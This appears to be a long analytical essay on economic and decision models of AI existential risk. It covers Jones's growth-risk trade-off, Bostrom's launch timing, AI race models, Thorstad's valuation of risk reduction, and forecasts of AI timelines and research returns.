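*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) considers an AI that raises growth to 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of ending human life. Society chooses how many years, T, to run it. Consumption per person rises by a factor of e^(0.1T), and humanity survives with probability e^(−0.01T). For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once and that survivors keep the higher consumption forever.

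A year with consumption c has utility

u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ), or ū + log c if γ = 1

Death has a utility of zero, and the constant ū makes life better than death. Jones sets ū so that a year of life is worth about $250,000, which is the usual American figure and roughly six times average consumption.

Each additional year of AI use raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent risk of extinction. This is worthwhile if a year of life is worth less than 10/1 = 10 years of consumption. The value of a year of life starts at six years of consumption and rises as people grow richer, so society should stop using AI when it reaches ten. A higher γ makes the value reach ten sooner.

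| γ | Years of running the AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33 percent |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57 percent | 4 percent |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27 percent | 2 percent |

If the AI carries a 2 percent risk each year, society shouldn't run it at all, even at γ = 1, because a year of life is already worth more than 10/2 = 5 years of consumption. At γ = 1, running the AI is justified only if the yearly risk is below about 1.7 percent. Jones says he made up both risk figures, so the 33 percent shouldn't be quoted without them.

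### What changes at γ = 1

If γ is above 1, the term c^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ) is negative and rises towards zero as consumption grows, so utility can never exceed ū. At γ = 2, with present consumption set to 1, Jones's utility function is 7 − 1/c. Life today has a utility of 6, and life with infinite wealth 7. If γ is 1 or below, utility has no upper limit.

Now suppose the AI either kills everyone at once, with probability δ, or gives the survivors unlimited consumption. The gamble is worthwhile if (1 − δ)ū is greater than present utility, so the largest acceptable risk is

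δ* = 1 − u(now)/ū

The acceptable risk is 1 − 6/7, or 14 percent, at γ = 2 and about 8 percent at γ = 3. As γ falls towards 1, ū grows without limit and the acceptable risk approaches 100 percent. At γ = 1 or below, any chance of survival is enough to justify the risk. Jones finds that result unappealing and notes that many economists use a γ above 1.

The gamble looks worse if people would have grown richer without AI. Jones assumes 2 percent growth without AI and a death rate of 1 percent a year, and he discounts the future by another 1 percent a year. The table shows the largest acceptable one-off risk of extinction, in percent. The row for γ = 1.5 is calculated from his formula, and the other rows are his own figures.

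| γ | 10 percent growth | Unlimited consumption | 10 percent growth, death rate halved | Unlimited consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35 | 93 | 57 | 95 |
| 1.5 | 10 | 17 | 34 | 38 |
| 2 | 4.9 | 7.1 | 29 | 30 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 27 | 27 |

The threshold at γ = 1 applies only if consumption becomes unlimited, which may never happen even with explosive growth. With 10 percent growth, the same formula gives an acceptable risk of 26 percent at γ = 1.1, 36 percent at γ = 1 and 56 percent at γ = 0.9, reaching 100 percent only at γ = 0.8. The acceptable risk is very sensitive to γ but has no threshold at 1, so a small error around 1 doesn't reverse the conclusion.

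### Longer lives

An AI that could raise growth to 10 percent might also cure cancer and heart disease. If it halved the death rate, the acceptable risk at γ = 2 would rise from 4.9 to 29 percent. Most of that increase would come from longer lives rather than greater wealth. The death rate and the extra discount together reduce the weight of the future by 2 percent a year, and halving the death rate lowers this to 1.5 percent. Even at constant consumption, the future is then worth a third more, which justifies a risk of 1 − 1.5/2 = 25 percent whatever γ is.

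If γ is 2 or more, the acceptable risk depends more on whether lives get longer than on the exact value of γ. Raising γ from 2 to 3 cuts the acceptable risk by more than half if lives stay the same length, but only from 29 to 27 percent if the death rate halves. When γ is closer to 1, the two matter about equally.

If AI lengthens lives, the discount rate also has a threshold. In one case, Jones discounts the future at 0.55 percent a year without AI and 0.05 percent with it. The acceptable risk for unlimited consumption is then 91 percent even at γ = 3, compared with 0.9 percent if AI doesn't lengthen lives. If the rate with AI fell to zero, the future would have infinite value and any risk short of certain extinction would be acceptable.

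Part of this comes from a fixed birth rate, which makes the population grow faster when people live longer. Jones also works out a case with a fixed number of births each year and no discounting. In that case, doubling lifespans doubles the population, and a utilitarian would accept an extinction risk of up to 50 percent in exchange. Someone who doesn't think a larger population can make up for a risk to everybody would reject that result, whatever the value of γ.

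### When faster growth lowers total risk

In Jones's model, stopping is perfectly safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner drop that assumption in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), since nuclear weapons and engineered diseases would remain dangerous even if technology stood still. They distinguish between state risk, which comes from the technology a society already has, and transition risk, which comes from introducing new technology.

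If the only risk is state risk, faster growth can lower the total risk by shortening the time humanity spends in danger. A century at a level of technology with a 0.1 percent yearly risk of catastrophe carries a total risk of about 9.5 percent, while 50 years carries 4.9 percent. But faster growth can't help if the yearly risk never falls towards zero, because a catastrophe is then certain eventually, however fast growth is.

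Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect safer times ahead because richer societies will pay more for safety. In their model, the yearly risk is proportional to A^α x^β, where A is the level of technology and x is the share of potential consumption that people keep rather than give up for safety. The parameter α measures how much new technology adds to risk, and β measures how much sacrifice reduces it. If β is no greater than α, people can't reduce the risk while keeping their present consumption, and only a collapse in consumption could prevent a catastrophe. Aschenbrenner warned in an earlier draft that catastrophe might be unavoidable under some conditions.

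If β is greater than α, the outcome depends on γ, again with a threshold at 1. If γ is above 1, the value of the future has an upper limit while extra consumption matters less and less, so a planner keeps shifting resources into safety. The yearly risk first rises and later falls exponentially, and humanity has some chance of never suffering a catastrophe. If γ is 1 or less, the risk doesn't fall fast enough and that chance is zero.

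In the long run, the yearly risk falls at a rate of

(β − α)(γ − 1)/(β + γ − 1) × the growth rate of technology

Suppose the risk is 0.1 percent a year today and starts to fall at this rate, with Trammell and Aschenbrenner's values of α = 1, β = 2 and 2 percent growth. In the row for γ = 0.9, the risk stays constant.

| γ | Yearly fall in the risk | Chance of surviving a century | Chance of surviving indefinitely |
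|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | None | 90 percent | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.1 percent | 91 percent | 35 percent |
| 1.5 | 0.4 percent | 92 percent | 78 percent |
| 3 | 1.0 percent | 94 percent | 90 percent |

Crossing the threshold makes almost no difference for a century. It matters a great deal to someone who cares about the very distant future.

The benefit of speed is also modest. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, with γ at 1.5, humanity has about a 65 percent chance of surviving indefinitely. Jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points. If AI provided that jump but carried a one-off extinction risk above 1.1 percent, the risk would outweigh the gain.

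### When faster growth raises it

Trammell and Aschenbrenner model transition risk by making yearly risk proportional to the speed of development raised to the power ζ. Developing a given set of technologies twice as fast multiplies the yearly risk by 2^ζ but takes half the time, so it multiplies the total risk by 2^(ζ − 1). Without a policy response, faster growth lowers total risk if ζ is below 1 and raises it if ζ is above 1. In Jones's first model, ζ is exactly 1, so total risk depends on the amount of AI-driven growth but not on its speed. A ζ above 1 seems plausible for AI if faster development leaves less time to test each system.

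A good policy response moves this threshold. If a planner is already paying for safety and responds optimally to faster growth, a brief acceleration raises total risk only if ζ exceeds 1 + β/(γ − 1). When β = 2, the threshold is 5 for γ = 1.5 and 2 for γ = 3. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their formula exaggerates the effect because it assumes that one safety measure covers every experiment under way. Testing wastewater for new diseases can do this, but each laboratory needs its own protective equipment.

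A complete halt eliminates transition risk, but slower growth may not reduce it. In their updated abstract, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually positive and "may easily be high". 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) treats this as a case against slowing down. But it also quotes a passage from the new version in which Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that faster growth raises transition risk when the yearly risk rises more than in proportion to the rate of experimentation.

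Faster growth can also be harmful if safety improves with time rather than with wealth. In one of the 2024 paper's examples, the yearly risk is A/(1 + t)², where A is the level of technology and t is time, so safety measures improve at the same pace however fast technology grows. Total risk over time is finite if A grows as (1 + t)^0.5, but infinite if A grows as (1 + t)^1.5, which makes a catastrophe certain.

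The result is hard to apply to AI mainly because it covers an acceleration of all technology together. It does not cover speeding up AI while defences against its misuse develop at the old pace, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that choosing which technologies to accelerate may matter more than overall speed. They also assume that governments respond well, though they cite Shulman and Thornley's argument that present policy is far from optimal.

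### Bostrom's case for launching, and for waiting

Jones leaves out the possibility that AI becomes safer if society waits. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extends Jones's model to include pauses. After correcting an error in the code in 2025, Houlden found that a pause is best in some cases.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) is mainly about when to launch superintelligence. Bostrom counts only people now alive and starts by measuring outcomes in years of life. These people have about 40 years left on average, but would have about 1,400 if superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. By this measure, launching it now is better than never launching it unless the chance that it kills everyone exceeds 1 − 40/1,400, or 97 percent. If success added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33 percent.

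If safety work reduces the risk over time, waiting may be better still. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after a success (1/1,400), ρ the discount rate and r the rate at which the AI risk falls. Launching at once is best only if the risk is at or below

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + ρ + r)

The table gives this limit in percent. The last column uses Bostrom's version for a life that becomes twice as good after the launch.

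| Yearly fall in AI risk | No discounting | 3 percent discount rate | 3 percent, and life twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | 44 | 72 |
| 1 percent | 69 | 37 | 61 |
| 10 percent | 19 | 15 | 25 |
| 50 percent | 3.4 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

When the risk is above the limit, the advice is to wait if the risk is falling and never to launch if it isn't. With an initial risk of 50 percent and no discounting, the best delay is 9.4 years if the risk falls by 10 percent a year, and 3.9 years if it falls by 50 percent. Reducing the risk faster makes waiting worthwhile at lower risks, but also shortens the wait.

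Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system, so he favours building the system quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good, for example by moving the work to less careful developers.

He also allows for extra years losing value as lives get longer. The γ for years of life is separate from the γ for consumption, and he takes a range of 0.15 to 0.35 from health economics studies. At his central value of 0.26, the 97 percent limit for launching now or never falls only to 93 percent. If this γ were 1 or above, his utility function would make immediate death infinitely bad and rule out an immediate launch. The estimates are well below that threshold, although it is hard to know how people would value a life of 1,400 years.

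In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for acceleration, which Häggström calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances. That reading fits the paper's low-risk cases better than the case with a nine-year delay. A commenter on the LessWrong version called the calculation technically correct but nearly irrelevant to policy, because it assumes away most of the moral and practical problems, and expected people to quote it in favour of acceleration anyway. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse this way of counting on its own, but that it could form part of a more plausible view.

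The 97 percent limit also does not depend on who gets the extra years. Bostrom notes that the risk can be read as the expected share of people who die. A launch certain to kill 96 percent of people would then pass the simplest version of his test, because the remaining 4 percent would gain more years in total than the others lost.

### What data can settle

Economists can estimate γ from people's choices, but these papers only cite others' estimates. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5 as a central value, cite three studies to support a γ above 1, and describe estimates of 2 or less as standard in macroeconomics. They give no error range. In Jones's model, the acceptable risk for 10 percent growth falls from 36 percent at γ = 1 to 4.9 percent at γ = 2, so we can't tell from this evidence whether a 10 percent risk would be acceptable.

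Data on how much people at different incomes pay for safety could narrow the range for γ. In Jones's utility function, a 1 percent rise in consumption from its present level raises the dollar value of a year of life by (γ + 1/6) percent, which is about 1.2 percent at γ = 1 and 2.2 percent at γ = 2. That difference is large enough to look for. But the claim that utility has an upper limit depends on how utility behaves for people many times richer than anyone alive, and no such data cover them.

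The answer also depends on the value of a year of life. Jones sets it at six times consumption, while Trammell and Aschenbrenner use four times to allow for countries poorer than the United States. If an AI carries a 2 percent risk of extinction each year, society should not run it at all under Jones's figure. With the lower figure and γ = 1, society should run it for ten years and accept an 18 percent risk of extinction.

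Evidence on what safety spending achieves is much thinner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose α and β partly to make their illustration clear. They support their assumption of diminishing returns to safety spending with general reasoning and Shulman and Thornley's cost-effectiveness estimates. They also cite Toby Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million on reducing existential risk in 2020, but consider it far too low because it omits regulation and work with other aims. Even an accurate total wouldn't show how much the spending reduced risk.

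We also can't use better data to decide whose survival counts, or whether a 10 percent chance of extinction is worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people. Jones treats the two as equally bad and acknowledges that many people disagree. Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) weighs the risk from AI against other extinction risks instead of against ordinary deaths. If those other risks total 0.1 percent a year and safety work cuts the AI risk by 10 percent a year, this way of counting favours waiting until the AI risk is below about 1 percent. With the same rate of safety progress and no discounting, Bostrom's way of counting would favour launching at an AI risk of 19 percent.

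## Which other AI risk arguments turn on a threshold, and which do not?

Jones and Bostrom ask how much risk a single decision-maker should accept on everyone's behalf. In practice, several companies and countries are developing AI at once, and each might take more risk than it would alone to finish first. Some models of such races have thresholds. Arguments about the value of preventing extinction and the likelihood of an AI catastrophe mostly don't have thresholds, but they can be just as sensitive to a doubtful input.

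### How rivalry erodes safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a capability at random between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team. The enmity e runs from 0, where teams don't care who wins, to 1, where losing is as bad as a disaster. If μ is large, capability decides the race and a team gains little by reducing safety.

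Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all choose the same s. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se, so the gain is εse/μ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now less safe, which costs ε/n. The gain and the cost balance at

s = μ/(en)

If μ is at least en, no team gains by cutting safety, so every team chooses complete safety. Below that, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en).

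The risk of disaster rises gradually as μ falls below the threshold en. With two teams and an enmity of 1, the risk is zero at μ = 2, 5 percent at μ = 1.9 and 50 percent at μ = 1. Safety falls in proportion to μ and reaches zero only at μ = 0, so a small error in μ never turns a safe race into a disastrous one.

Safety can also reach zero when skill does matter, if every team knows every capability. Suppose the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ and chooses safety s. The second team can narrowly overtake it by choosing safety s − Δ, for a payoff of s − Δ instead of the s(1 − e) it gets from losing, where e is the teams' enmity. Overtaking is worthwhile only if s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader chooses a safety of Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ is greater than e. With an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety of 0.5 if its lead is 0.5, 0.1 if its lead is 0.1, and zero if the teams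 are tied.

The table gives the chance of disaster, in percent, for two teams with an enmity of 1.

| μ | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 67 | 67 |
| 2 | 0 | 33 | 42 |
| 4 | 0 | 8 | 23 |

Once teams know their capabilities, the overall risk keeps falling as μ rises but no longer reaches zero at any value of μ. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information makes races more dangerous.

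Newer models do have abrupt changes. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously adjust their speed while safety research advances at a fixed pace. A shared disaster becomes possible whenever the leading firm gets ahead of safety research. Both firms race if the risk is low and hold back to the pace of safety research if it is high. At intermediate risk, either outcome can sustain itself, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

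Suppose, in a simplified case, that two firms' profits grow by 4 percent a year if both race and 2 percent if both keep to the pace of safety research, and that racing carries a constant yearly risk of disaster. Both firms then prefer that both hold back if the risk exceeds 2 percent a year, the difference between the two growth rates. They may still race above that threshold, because each expects the other to.

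In Fudenberg and Koh's earlier *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the threshold is a level of trust. If firms have too little confidence that a rival is rational enough to stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Learning sooner that a rival has stopped generally helps, although at intermediate levels of trust, slightly faster news can first make matters worse. Armstrong and colleagues' result differs because their teams learned who was ahead rather than whether a rival was holding back. In these models, whether openness makes a race safer therefore depends on what rivals can see.

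### When safer technology raises the total risk

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022, preliminary draft) models a race between two states that learn more about a dangerous technology over time. Until a state has mastered the technology, it can wait, deploy a limited version, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. Deploying the powerful version improves a state's chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt the two of them.

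In one of their examples, one state is ahead and losing the race is 30 percent as bad as a disaster. The last column of the table comes from solving the model with their settings.

| Risk of disaster each time a state deploys its most powerful version | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 16 percent | Both deploy it at once | 17 percent |
| 19 percent | The leader deploys a limited version and the laggard waits; both deploy the powerful version if the laggard catches up | 10 percent |
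| 22 percent | Both wait; both deploy limited versions if the laggard catches up | 4 percent |

Research that cut the risk of the powerful version from 22 to 16 percent would make the race about four times as dangerous, because both states would stop holding back. Even cutting it to 5 percent, the lowest value the example allows, would leave the overall risk at about 5 percent. The overall risk changes abruptly when the risk of the powerful version crosses about 17 or 20 percent, so an error of two or three points in estimating that risk could reverse the advice on whether a safety improvement helps. With greater enmity between the states, these changes happen at higher values, and the overall risk is never lower.

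These figures assume that the states settle on the least dangerous equilibrium available, and they also depend on the model's rule for who wins. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a related model by Trager and others, in which rivals respond to safer technology by taking more risk. The added risk usually cancels some or all of the benefit. Modeling Cooperation treats an increase in total risk as an edge case, "highly unlikely to apply in practice".

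In both models, better safety technology simply helps once rivals are already deploying the most powerful systems they can. A commenter on *Notes on risk compensation* thinks AI developers are close to that point, since they don't seem to be holding back much for safety. If so, better safety technology can't make them much less restrained, and the paradox doesn't apply to them for now.

### Has anyone measured these inputs?

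None of these race models includes measurements of enmity, trust, or how much speed a developer gains by cutting safety. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, comes closest to realistic numbers. In its three-company case, companies that race get through the most dangerous period of AI development in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common limit on research would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4 percent.

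Gan says that these figures describe a scenario. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan chose how sensitive the commercial prize is to speed so that the companies would race as fast as the scenario assumed, so the model can't be evidence that they would race. If the dangerous period lasts less than about 13 months, or the risk at full speed is below about 12 percent, no value for this sensitivity reproduces the assumed pace. Gan treats these cutoffs as limits of the fitting method, not as points where rivalry stops mattering.

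In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but raised the player's own chance of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum set at 10, 60 or 90 percent. Raising the maximum from 60 to 90 percent made no significant difference to behaviour, contrary to their preregistered hypothesis.

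Their rivals' choices mattered more. In unplanned analyses of 338 participants, the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high after the opponent had made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than those ahead. This supports the idea that rivalry drives risk-taking, but a setback in the game affected only the player who caused it, and a short game between volunteers doesn't measure how strongly OpenAI wants to avoid losing to Google. We don't know which side of any of these thresholds the real race is on.

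### What is it worth to reduce extinction risk?

Many philosophers hold that reducing the risk of extinction has astronomical value because so many people could live in the future. Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that a high estimate of the risk can weaken this case.

Suppose humanity faces the same risk of extinction, r, in every century, and each century it survives is worth v. Surviving the present century is then worth v + v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² and so on, which adds up to v/r. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of surviving it by fr. The value of the cut is therefore

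fr × v/r = fv

Halving the risk is worth half a century of human life whether the risk starts at 20 percent or at 2 percent. When the risk is higher, the same proportional cut is more likely to save humanity, but the future it saves is proportionally shorter. A cut of one percentage point, by contrast, is worth 0.01v/r, so it is worth less when the risk is higher.

If the risk drops to q from the next century onwards, surviving this century is worth v/q, and the value of the cut becomes fv × r/q. The table shows what a 10 percent cut is worth if the present risk is 20 percent.

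| Later risk per century, q | Value of the cut, in centuries |
|---|---|
| 20 percent | 0.1 |
| 5 percent | 0.4 |
| 1 percent | 2 |
| 0.1 percent | 20 |
| 0.01 percent | 200 |

Halving q, the level of later risk, always doubles the value of a safety project, so there is no critical level at which the value jumps. The value becomes infinite only if q is exactly zero, which would require perfect safety forever. But credible values of q span several factors of ten, so two people who agree about everything else can disagree a thousandfold about what the same project is worth.

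The cut is also worth less the later the risk falls. If the risk stays at 20 percent for N centuries and then drops to 0.1 percent, the cut is worth 16 centuries at N = 2, but only 2.8 at N = 10 and 0.4 at N = 20. Humanity would probably not survive 10 or 20 such centuries to reach the safe period. When the later risk is low, a higher present risk r makes the cut more valuable up to about r = 1/N, and less valuable beyond that. So a pessimist has a stronger case for action than an optimist if both expect two dangerous centuries, but usually a weaker case if both expect twenty. Even this reversal is gradual, since the value hardly changes with r near 1/N.

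### Will the risk ever fall for good?

The astronomer Carl Sagan and, more recently, Toby Ord have argued that humanity is in danger because its power has outgrown its wisdom, and that it could become much safer if its wisdom caught up. Thorstad replies that they say little about how this would happen or why the risk would fall so much. He considers greater unity between countries, for example. If a country with a twentieth of the world's population began to value everyone's survival, not just that of its own citizens, it would have at most twenty times as much reason to reduce the risk. But for humanity to have an even chance of lasting another million years, the risk would have to fall to about 0.007 percent a century, nearly three thousand times lower than 20 percent.

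Thorstad gives more weight to Aschenbrenner's argument that richer societies will spend more on safety. He objects that Aschenbrenner's original model ties risk to consumption, while the dangers that most worry pessimists, such as AI and engineered diseases, come from technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's later version partly meets this objection by tying risk to technology, though it still relies on governments to respond well. Thorstad explicitly sets aside the possibility that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by helping a single authority manage the remaining risks.

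Thorstad's critics think his argument needs more certainty than anyone can have. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* points out that the value of reducing risk stays modest only if the risk is almost certain never to fall close to zero. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the risk falls to 0.01 percent a century from next century on, and a 99 percent chance that it stays at 20 percent. The 10 percent cut in this century's risk is then worth 2.1 centuries on average, 21 times its value if the risk were sure to stay high. *Extinction risk and longtermism* makes a similar point by quoting Nick Beckstead, who thinks it is overconfident to be nearly certain that humanity will, or won't, last a billion years.

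This is a good reply to anyone who treats constant risk as certain, but it makes the answer depend on the chance of lasting safety, which nobody knows how to estimate. If that chance is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the average falls from 2.1 centuries to 0.3.

### Multiplying premises

Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI does not depend on a threshold. He breaks the path to catastrophe into several premises, gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, and multiplies the probabilities. Halving any one of them halves the estimate, so a critic who disputes one can easily work out how much the disagreement changes the result.

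Small errors can still add up if they are in the same direction. In a hypothetical argument with six premises, raising the probability of each from 60 to 70 percent raises their product from 4.7 to 11.8 percent.

A worse error is to treat premises as independent when they share a cause. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it is hard, each of the six premises has a 90 percent chance of being true, and if it is easy, a 30 percent chance. Each premise then has an overall probability of 60 percent. But the chance that all six are true is about 27 percent, nearly six times the 4.7 percent that comes from multiplying the separate probabilities. Carlsmith's method avoids this error in principle, because each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true. In practice, to estimate the fifth premise, people have to imagine a world in which four worrying things are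 true, and they may not adjust their estimates enough.

Multiplying the premises' probabilities also gives only the risk from the path those premises describe. If AI could cause a catastrophe even when one of the premises is false, the total risk is higher than the product.

### The biological-anchors forecast

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors was the leading AI timelines forecast of its day. She used comparisons with biological processes, such as the working of a human brain, to estimate how much computation it would take to train artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people. She then projected when developers could afford that much. Her central estimate was the early 2050s.

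Cotra's forecast changed smoothly with its inputs. In its simplest form, it used the same arithmetic as the steady-doubling forecasts of time horizons, with effective compute in place of the horizon. According to a 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, her inputs implied that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year. In later data from Epoch AI, the growth was 10.7-fold. Reaching a trillion times the effective compute developers had in 2020 would take about 22 years at the lower rate and 12 at the higher one. A tenfold error in the amount required would move the date by less than two years at either rate. These round figures don't reproduce Cotra's date, but they illustrate why her much-criticised biological comparisons mattered less than her growth rates.

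Most of the error came from Cotra's assumption that better algorithms would make training about 30 percent more efficient each year. The actual figure was about 200 percent. She had relied mainly on OpenAI's image-recognition study, whose 16-month doubling time implies about 68 percent a year, and then lowered that rate to allow for slower progress on a harder goal. Correcting this assumption alone cuts the 22 years to 13. When John Crox put all of Epoch's figures into Davidson's updated version of the model, its date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

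A model can therefore be badly wrong even when none of its inputs is near a threshold. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model, but she used a single value for the rate of algorithmic progress instead of a range. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research pointed this out and thought it made the forecast overconfident. Her forecast gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as the typical forecast made at the start of 2026.

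nostalgebraist's criticism, as the retrospective reports it, went deeper. He argued that the elaborate model was a wrapper around one assumption, that Moore's law would continue. If computing keeps getting cheaper at a steady rate, developers will eventually be able to afford any finite amount of it. Cotra's most extravagant comparison was with all the computation in the brains of every animal in evolutionary history, about 10^45 operations, against 10^23 for training GPT-3 in 2020. At 3.6-fold growth a year, even that takes only about 40 years. The inputs could move the date around within the century, but they could hardly produce the answer "never". For that, growth would have to stop short of the requirement, which is a threshold in the structure of the model that varying the growth rate wouldn't reveal.

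The retrospective replies that every forecast makes assumptions, and that computing power did keep growing. It gives nostalgebraist more credit for pointing out, almost in passing, that the figure for algorithms rested on a single paper about image classifiers. Yudkowsky had also attacked the structure, because he expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. No such approach had appeared by early 2026, though he was right that the predicted dates were too late.

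*A review of the Bio Anchors report* (2022) questioned whether the AI designs of the time could be scaled up to AGI. If they couldn't, the additional computing power Cotra projected would not have been enough, and better estimates of its growth would have made the forecast date more precise without correcting it.

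## What evidence could show which side of a threshold we are on?

Most published ranges for r, the returns to AI software research, include the threshold at 1. Such a range still implies a probability that r is above 1, and it gives a rough idea of how much more evidence would settle the question.

### From a range to a probability

Davidson and Houlden's range for r, 0.4 to 3.6 with a median of 1.2, gave a 58 percent chance that r exceeds 1. That is ln(3.6/1) / ln(3.6/0.4), the share of the range above 1 on a logarithmic scale. The hard limits are a simplification, since we can't rule out an r of 3.7. If 0.4 to 3.6 is instead the middle 90 percent of a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the standard deviation of ln r is ln 3 / 1.645 = 0.67. The threshold is then ln 1.2 = 0.18 below the median on that scale, or 0.27 standard deviations, which makes the chance 61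 percent.

The probability that r exceeds 1 depends heavily on the width of the distribution and hardly at all on which of these distributions we choose. To be 95 percent sure that r exceeds 1, with the same median, we would need a standard deviation of 0.11 instead of 0.67, which would give a 90 percent range of 1 to 1.44. Random error falls with the square root of the number of independent observations, so this sixfold reduction would take about 36 times as many observations.

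| Median estimate of r | Chance that r exceeds 1, with today's width | Observations needed for 95 percent, relative to now |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 56 percent | 133 times |
| 1.2 | 61 percent | 36 times |
| 1.5 | 73 percent | 7 times |
| 2 | 85 percent | 2.5 times |

New data would also move the median. If the lognormal range fairly summarizes what we know now, then with 36 times as much data we would have a 50 percent chance of becoming at least 95 percent sure that r is above 1, and a 29 percent chance of becoming that sure that it is below 1. In the remaining 21 percent of cases, we would still be less than 95 percent sure either way.

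These multiples are only a rough guide, because Davidson and Houlden chose the width by judgement rather than calculating it from a sample. The value of r may also change while people are measuring it. In their chain of adjustments, r falls by 0.17 each time software becomes ten times as efficient. Little more than one tenfold improvement would therefore lower r from 1.2 to 1, and collecting 36 times the data could easily take longer.

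### Errors that more data would repeat

More observations don't reduce an error that all of them share. Suppose every estimate of r is off by the same unknown factor, typically about 35 percent in either direction. If the median estimate were 1.2, even unlimited data could not raise the chance that r exceeds 1 above 73 percent. Reaching 95 percent would require a typical shared error of less than about 12 percent.

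The shared errors in this literature are much larger. Choosing OpenAI's doubling time for image recognition over Epoch AI's changed Davidson's estimate by a factor of 1.8. If the elasticity of substitution σ between research labour and computing power is 1, holding chips fixed cuts r to about a third. In computer chess, where the estimate of r is 0.83, about twice as much data could establish with 95 percent confidence that r is below 1, but it would not show whether language models resemble chess programs.

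Historical data are especially little help in estimating σ, because companies' staff and computing power grew together. The table shows how much faster research would go with more labour and the same chips, assuming equal weights for the two inputs and a λ of 0.6.

| Increase in research labour | σ = 2 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.25 times | 1.23 times | 1.19 times |
| 10 times | 2.4 times | 2.0 times | 1.4 times |
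| 100 times | 7.7 times | 4.0 times | 1.5 times |

If labour only doubles, a study has to measure the speed of research to within a few percent to tell these cases apart. If labour increases a hundredfold, a rough measurement would be enough. A company can run a hundred times as many AI agents for a trial, though it can't hire a hundred times as many people.

### The experiments Ho and Whitfill want

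Ho and Whitfill concluded from their estimates that researchers had learned most of what they could from existing data and would now learn more from experiments. They proposed three experiments.

The first would give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how much they achieve. Randomising matters because companies tend to give the most chips to their most promising projects, which would make chips look more useful than they are. Varying the number of AI agents as well would test σ directly.

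The second would check whether methods that work in small models also work in large ones. The training method Muon, for example, came out of the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* reports that Muon cut training time in the speedrun by 21 percent. An experimenter could train models of several sizes with and without such a method and measure how much of the saving remains as the models get larger. Doing this for many methods, chosen in advance, would show how far small experiments can replace large ones, and so whether better software makes limited computing power less of a constraint.

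Such tests are expensive. OpenRSI, a research community building tests for AI research agents, lists a task using models of 550 million to 2.5 billion parameters, where each run takes 18,432 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, one run costs about $37,000 and fifty cost $1.8 million, even though these models are tiny by current standards. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that a test at the frontier needs as much computing power as a frontier training run, and few organisations have that much.

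Their third experiment would separate the contribution of data from that of algorithms, for example by training old and new algorithms on both old and new data. Suppose new software needs a third of the computing power that last year's did, and new data alone would have cut the requirement to half. Data then account for 63 percent of the improvement on a logarithmic scale. If AI could not improve data, Ho and Whitfill's company-based estimate of r would fall from 0.96 to about 0.35 in this example. The experiment should include data that AI wrote or selected, to test whether this reduction applies.

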